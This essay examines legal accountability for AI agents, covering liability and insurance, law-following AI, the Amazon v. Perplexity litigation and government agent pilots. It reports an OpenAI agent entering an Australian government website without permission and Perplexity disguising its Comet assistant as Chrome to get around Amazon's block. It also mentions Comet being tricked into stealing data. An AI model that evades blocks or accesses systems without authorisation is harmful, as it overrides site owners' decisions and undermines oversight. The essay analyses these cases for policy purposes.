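Ships are few and hard to copy, but a company can create thousands of agents for a task that lasts a minute, so registering operators would be more practical than registering every agent. People who intend harm still won't register unless websites block unregistered agents, and an installer who wants customers has little reason to block them. A register would probably work best where businesses already routinely turn customers away, as in banking.

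Compulsory insurance deals most directly with insolvency. It would pay Maria's neighbour for her flooring even if every company in the chain had failed. It might also make companies more careful, if insurers charged less for safer agents. O'Keefe and colleagues report doubts about this, because insurance against cyberattacks, a similar risk, doesn't seem to have improved security much. Insurers have to measure a risk before they can price it, and they have little experience with agents.

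Many agents can also fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $50,000 loss. If the losses are independent, it pays out about $5 million in a typical year. If all the agents share a model and the same flaw causes every loss, it pays nothing in most years and $500 million in a bad one. The average annual payout is the same, but only a very large insurer could survive the bad year. Lawmakers could limit compulsory cover to injuries and losses suffered by outsiders, and perhaps have the state cover the largest disasters. A deposit is simpler than insurance but suits only small, frequent losses.

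A more radical proposal would give agents limited legal personality, so that a victim could sue the agent itself. Chaffer and colleagues treat this as a practical device and do not claim that agents have moral status. They point out that maritime law has long allowed claims against a ship when its owners are distant or unknown. Legal personality for agents might similarly help victims when the deployer is untraceable or foreign.

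But a court can seize a ship in port and sell it, whereas a copy of an agent may be worth nothing. If only the agent were liable, its owner could give it $100 and leave victims with the rest of the loss. Chaffer and colleagues recognise a related danger, that an operator could keep an agent's abilities and money while discarding the identity that owes its debts. Legal personality would therefore help victims only if the agent had to hold enough money or insurance to pay them, and a law could require that without making the agent a legal person.

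### Agents that refuse to break the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that in high-stakes settings such as government, agents should refuse to break the law even when their principals order them to. The law would place duties directly on the agents and require companies to design them to comply. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to agency law, which assumes that a human agent must obey the law even when working for someone else. Without that assumption, a principal could profit from crimes by having others commit them.

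The case is strongest for AI agents used by governments, where liability is the weakest deterrent. Officials often have immunity from lawsuits, and a government can absorb damages that would ruin a company. An agent that simply carries out its instructions also lacks a human employee's conscience and fear of prison. Few workshop participants disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human ones.

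The proposal is mainly about future agents that match human experts at computer work. It relies on models' growing ability to read laws as written, so that nobody has to translate every statute into code. But it has the problem that Pistor and Xu describe, because the agent has to fill the gap itself when a law doesn't clearly cover an act. A model used in a million agents could settle a question like the one about electricity a million times before any judge considered it. Its developer would also have to decide whether the agent should follow a law's literal words or its purpose.

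An agent can also obey the law too strictly. O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop proceedings that people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and that legislators may not have meant some rules to apply every time. An agent might also refuse requests unequally. If its model had learned that men commit more violent crime than women, it might refuse a man's request but accept the same request from a woman.

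Existing law may also require too little of agents. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) observes that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at an agent's speed and scale. One homeowner can legally ask five installers for quotes, but if every homeowner's agent asked every installer in the country, the installers would have little time for other work. Many laws also depend on intention, which is hard to apply to software.

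This proposal would do little for Maria because the maintenance plan was legal. It would be more useful to the Australian government, whose website an OpenAI agent entered without permission. Even then, the agent would have needed to recognise that getting around a block was unlawful, rather than treat the block as a technical obstacle.

### Courts and contracts built into software

Chaffer and colleagues propose combining several of these ideas in one system. Each agent would have a lasting identity that its operator couldn't transfer, along with machine-readable limits on what it may do. Online arbitrators would settle disputes, and an agent's record and any judgments against it would follow it across platforms. Disclosure rules, audits and insurance would support the system.

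This could make small and cross-border claims worth bringing. Suppose the platform held back the first $50 of maintenance payments until a cancellation period ended. If Maria objected, an arbitrator could compare her instruction with the installer's terms and return the money within a day. She wouldn't need to know which country the second agent's operator was in.

The arrangement can return only money it controls, so a claim for $12,000 in flood damage would still go to an ordinary court unless someone had insured against it. It also can't stop people from using agents outside the system. Whoever writes the machine-readable rules and chooses the arbitrators would hold much of the power to fill gaps in the law, without having been elected or appointed to do so. Chaffer and colleagues offer an untested framework and assume that agents will become much more independent.

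Pistor and Xu's history of financial markets describes a precedent for this kind of private rule-making. Fraud changed faster than courts or legislatures could respond, so stock exchanges began requiring companies to disclose information before listing their shares. But an exchange can effectively punish only its own members, and state regulators later took on much of the work.

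## What these gaps keep agents from doing for society

Suppose the boiler bill leaves Maria short of money and she asks her agent to apply for a $900 heating grant. The agent can probably fill in the form, but the grants office may not let it log in. If the agent enters the wrong income, Maria loses the grant.

Chan and colleagues name three barriers that could hold back useful agents: poor reliability, a lack of effective oversight, and no recourse when something goes wrong. They draw a comparison with HTTPS, the protocol that secures web connections and so made a huge market in online shopping possible. That is a fair example of how technology for trust can open up a market. But an agent might not be filing Maria's application for any of four reasons:

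- **Capability.** It gets 30 applications in 100 wrong.
- **Trust.** It gets 99 in 100 right, but the office refuses its login, or nobody will correct the hundredth.
- **Cost.** An adviser has to spend 25 minutes checking a form that she could fill in herself in 30.
- **Slowness.** Nobody objects, but the office replaces its software once a decade.

Better credentials and clearer law would help mainly with the second.

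### Where people delegate and where they hold back

In its 2026 study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of what agents did through its programming interface, while health care, finance and other fields each accounted for a few per cent at most. It also estimated that only 0.8% of the agents' actions were irreversible. The figures cover one company's customers, and programmers tend to be the first to use tools that other programmers build. Even so, the difference between software and other fields is large, and the table suggests why.

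| Work | Can someone undo a mistake? | Can someone check the result? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Usually, by restoring an earlier version | Mostly, by running tests | The company that uses the agent |
| Benefits claim | Often, but the money may arrive months late | Partly. The claimant has to know the rules. | The claimant |
| Prescription | Not once the patient has taken the wrong drug | Often only a clinician can | The patient, and whoever has to pay compensation |
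| Bank transfer | Only if the bank can recall the money | Yes, for the account and the amount | The customer or the bank, depending on who authorised it |
| Legal filing | Sometimes, unless a deadline has passed | A lawyer can | The client, and the lawyer who signed |

Coding does best in every column, but that doesn't prove trust is the reason. Automatic checks both reassure users and make agents better at coding, and adoption figures can't separate the two effects.

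The law on responsibility for legal filings is fairly complete, but people still hold back from delegating them to agents. In American federal courts, a lawyer or an unrepresented party must sign every filing and answer for it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The use of agents here is limited by how often they make mistakes and how long a lawyer takes to check their work.

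In banking, the gap is more legal than technical. An agent can copy an account number and software can check it, but the customer may not know who pays if the agent sends money to the wrong place. Federal rules cap what American consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, often at $50 if they report the problem quickly. The cap doesn't cover transfers by a person the customer gave access to, until she tells the bank to stop them. An AI agent isn't a person, so it is unclear whether a customer who gave one her password would keep this protection. More capable agents wouldn't settle that question, which needs a clearer rule.

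Surveys suggest that distrust limits what people use AI for more than whether they use it. In a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, some 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. This is weak evidence about delegation because the survey covered AI in general, before most people had tried an agent. Still, the results fit the wish for human oversight in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*.

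### When the site says no

The lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity concerns an agent that can do what its user wants but that Amazon refuses to allow on its site. The agent is the assistant built into Perplexity's browser, Comet. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, when a user asks the assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's computer, not Perplexity's servers, then contacts Amazon.

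In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), accused Perplexity of disguising its assistant, Comet, as Google's Chrome browser. He wrote that Amazon blocked the assistant in August 2025 and that Perplexity released within 24 hours a version that got around the block. Amazon sued that November under the federal hacking law and a similar California statute.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site. According to Search Engine Journal, she treated the user's consent and Amazon's authorisation as separate requirements, so a shopper who shared her login had met only the first. Two appeals judges suspended the order about a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

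On 4 August, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the court ban Amazon had won on Perplexity's AI shopping tools. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes this as the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person and called the assistant a tool, so in their view the user accessed Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using a browser with such an assistant.

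This resembles the tool reading of contract law, under which a court would probably treat the agent's acceptance as Maria's own. Together, the two would let Maria shop through her agent and make her responsible for what it buys. But the court decided only what "access" means in this statute, for a product built this way. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges' statement that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

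### What each side argues

Amazon argues that an app that buys things for customers should operate openly and respect a seller's decision about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Kaba added that Comet may not choose the best price or delivery option, and that it doesn't let customers add an item to an existing delivery. He also cited reports that attackers could trick Comet into stealing data or falling for phishing emails. If Comet hides that it is an agent, Amazon can't watch for such problems.

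Perplexity says it is defending people's right to choose their own AI. It also said agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon, which suggests Amazon has a commercial reason to keep them out. In a brief supporting Perplexity, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and three other organisations argued that Amazon's reading of the law would give companies a veto over how the public uses openly available web pages. Anyone can view most of Amazon's product pages without an account. The organisations also warned that the threat of criminal liability would deter useful tools and weaken competition.

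The two sides also describe Comet's handling of passwords differently. Kaba wrote that Perplexity's terms give it broad rights to collect passwords, while the brief states that passwords never leave the user's device. Both could be right, since a company's terms may permit collection that its software doesn't carry out.

Amazon's case for making agents identify themselves is persuasive, because a shop that can't tell agents from people can't trace a faulty agent or warn its owner. Its comparison to delivery apps is weaker, because a restaurant has to cook and package each order for the app, whereas Comet uses the pages that Amazon already shows to shoppers. A personal shopper is a closer comparison, though an agent, unlike a personal shopper, can visit a shop thousands of times an hour.

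Identifying an agent also makes it easy to block. Chan and colleagues propose "agent channels", which would keep agents' traffic separate from everyone else's. Amazon could use such a channel to slow agents down or inspect what they do, or it could close the channel. Perplexity therefore has little reason to identify Comet without some assurance that Amazon will let it in. A rule could require an agent to identify itself and prove its user's authority, and require the site to then give it the same access as the user unless the site can point to a specific risk. No court has adopted such a rule in this case.

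### From hacking law to contract

The August ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to admit anyone, and the judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. FindLaw (2026) reports that on 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), which also quotes the panel's view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

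Amazon then changed its approach and on 21 September filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The evening before, it had begun to block Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. People who sent Muse shopping saw a popup about an "unauthorized AI agent". Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said in advance that Muse can't see users' passwords or payment methods.

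A website can win on contract law even after losing an argument about the hacking law. Ropes & Gray recount how hiQ Labs, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, won its argument about the hacking law in the same appeals court in 2022. A trial judge then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. A contract claim against Perplexity may be harder, since its customers are the ones who agreed to Amazon's terms when they shopped.

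At a hearing on 20 November, the judge in Amazon's suit against Perplexity indicated that at least one claim, about Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December she had cut some of Amazon's claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case continues, with no final decision on whether a site may turn away an agent that its own customer has authorised.

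Amazon could also enforce its terms against its customers. Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog where McCarthy wrote, warns that people could face serious legal risk if they had to check their permission to visit every site. He also thinks sites need some power to keep hostile visitors out but will claim more than they need, and he expects no easy answer.

Perfect credentials would settle only part of this dispute. They could show Amazon which agent was visiting and on whose behalf, which might ease its security concerns. But they wouldn't replace the revenue Amazon loses when no person sees its ads, so the dispute is partly about who profits from the customer rather than about trust.

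### Agents that act for citizens

A grants office doesn't sell advertising, so it might be more willing to accept Maria's agent. The agent may not even need the office's cooperation. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that an agent in a browser uses the same links, buttons and forms as its user, so a site doesn't have to build anything for it. Maria could sign in and let the agent complete the application, and the office might never know that an agent had done it.

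Governments have begun to offer agents of their own. The pilots below differ mainly in how much harm a mistake can do.

- **Ukraine** added an AI agent to its Diia public services portal in September 2025, starting with income certificates. The portal already knows who has signed in, the citizen's request serves as the mandate, and she can ask again if the certificate is wrong.
- **The United Kingdom** announced in January 2026 that Anthropic would help it build an assistant for GOV.UK, its public services website. The plan was to start by guiding job seekers to work, training and support, and to let users control what the assistant remembers.
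- **Utah** announced a pilot the same month in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system acts alone.

If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the rule of three would put Utah's error rate below about 1.2%. That could still mean up to 1,200 mistakes in 100,000 renewals, so the state also needs a way to find mistakes after the doctors stop reviewing. Renewals are a sensible place to begin because renewing a drug that a doctor has already prescribed is safer than choosing a new one.

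In all three cases, the government chose or approved the agent. This solves much of the identity problem that outside agents face, but it leaves open whose interests the agent serves. An agent run by the grants office has no obvious reason to look for every allowance Maria could claim, and she may not want to tell it about a doubtful point before deciding whether to apply. An agent of her own would work for her, but the office would need rules for dealing with it.

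The rules for human helpers show what rules for AI agents would have to cover. The US Social Security Administration lets claimants appoint a representative in writing. The representative must be an individual, and one who isn't a lawyer must generally have a good reputation. A reputation test makes no sense for software, so an office would have to examine the agent's supplier instead. The written appointment would need to state which benefit the agent may claim, which records it may use, and whether it may accept a decision or only submit the form.

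Appeals need the most care. A notice that the Social Security Administration sends to a representative has the same legal effect as one sent to the claimant, who usually has 60 days to appeal. If the same rule covered AI agents, Maria's agent could file the refusal as routine mail, and she would lose her right to challenge it. The office should also notify her directly and count the 60 days from the date of that notice.

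An office with little money could start by setting up a way to cancel an agent's submission and restore the earlier record. Chan and colleagues point out that such "rollbacks", unlike identifiers for agents, are useful even if nobody else adopts them.

### Who loses under strict and loose rules

If a government office accepted only agents tied to a verified person, fraud would be harder, but the World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people worldwide have no official proof of identity. Others have documents but good reasons to withhold them, such as a woman whose violent former partner works for the local council. If the check wrongly rejects 2% of a million applicants, it turns away 20,000 people. Most could still apply at a counter or by phone, unless the office has closed those routes because agents made them seem unnecessary.

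Verified identity also reduces people's privacy somewhat. Even if an intermediary kept Maria's name from the office, the agent's supplier would still see a great deal. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* describes a lawsuit, filed in November 2026, in which two Comet users accuse Perplexity of collecting the addresses of sites they visited after they had switched tracking off. One says he used the browser for banking and medical research, and the other for legal strategies in child custody proceedings. No court has ruled on these allegations. Whether or not they are true, people who rely on an agent for benefits, health and family matters have more to lose from this kind of tracking than people who use one for everyday shopping.

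Loose rules hurt other people. Suppose two claimants use the same agent, which makes a mistake in 5% of applications, and each mistake costs the claimant the $900 grant. One reads official letters easily and catches 90% of the mistakes in time. The other is ill, reads the language poorly and catches 20%. Their average losses are:

- 5% × 10% × $900 = $4.50 for the first claimant
- 5% × 80% × $900 = $36 for the second

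The second claimant loses eight times as much, but she may also gain the most from using an agent because she finds the form hardest to complete alone. A rule that makes every user responsible for supervising her agent treats both claimants the same. Free human help with checking would narrow the gap between them, as would an office that corrects honest mistakes without a penalty.

### The case for going slowly

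Some people would say that slow adoption is good while so much remains unsettled. An office that waits a year can learn from other offices' mistakes and buy a better agent. Early choices of protocol can also be hard to reverse. The intrusions of 2026 showed that even a leading developer could take months to notice what its agents had done to a government website. An agency that can't yet detect or correct mistakes has good reason to keep agents away from important decisions.

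But waiting also harms people who are easy to overlook. The US tax agency estimates that about one in five eligible workers don't claim the earned income tax credit, a payment for people on low wages. Suppose heating grants follow a similar pattern, so that of 1,000 eligible people, 800 claim successfully on their own and 200 never apply. If everyone used an agent that failed 5% of the time, 190 of the 200 would gain $900 each, a total of $171,000. But 40 of the 800 would lose grants they would otherwise have received, a total of $36,000.

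The agent produces a large net gain, but the 40 people who lose out are not the ones who benefit. If the office lets them correct their applications, they get their money late and the case for delay is weak. If it doesn't, the office is asking them to give up their grants so that other people can get theirs. Delay can be the better choice for medicines, where one wrong drug may do more harm than hundreds of saved appointments do good. The case for delay therefore depends more on what happens to people after an error than on the agent's error rate alone.

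Delay also affects honest users more than dishonest ones. Chan and colleagues observe that poor reliability and a lack of recourse may not deter people with malicious aims. A fraudster can tolerate an agent that fails 95 times in 100, so an office that uses no agents still has to defend itself against other people's.

An office also can't fully control how quickly people start using agents. If it offers Maria no approved way to use one, she can still share her password or let a browser fill in the form unattended.
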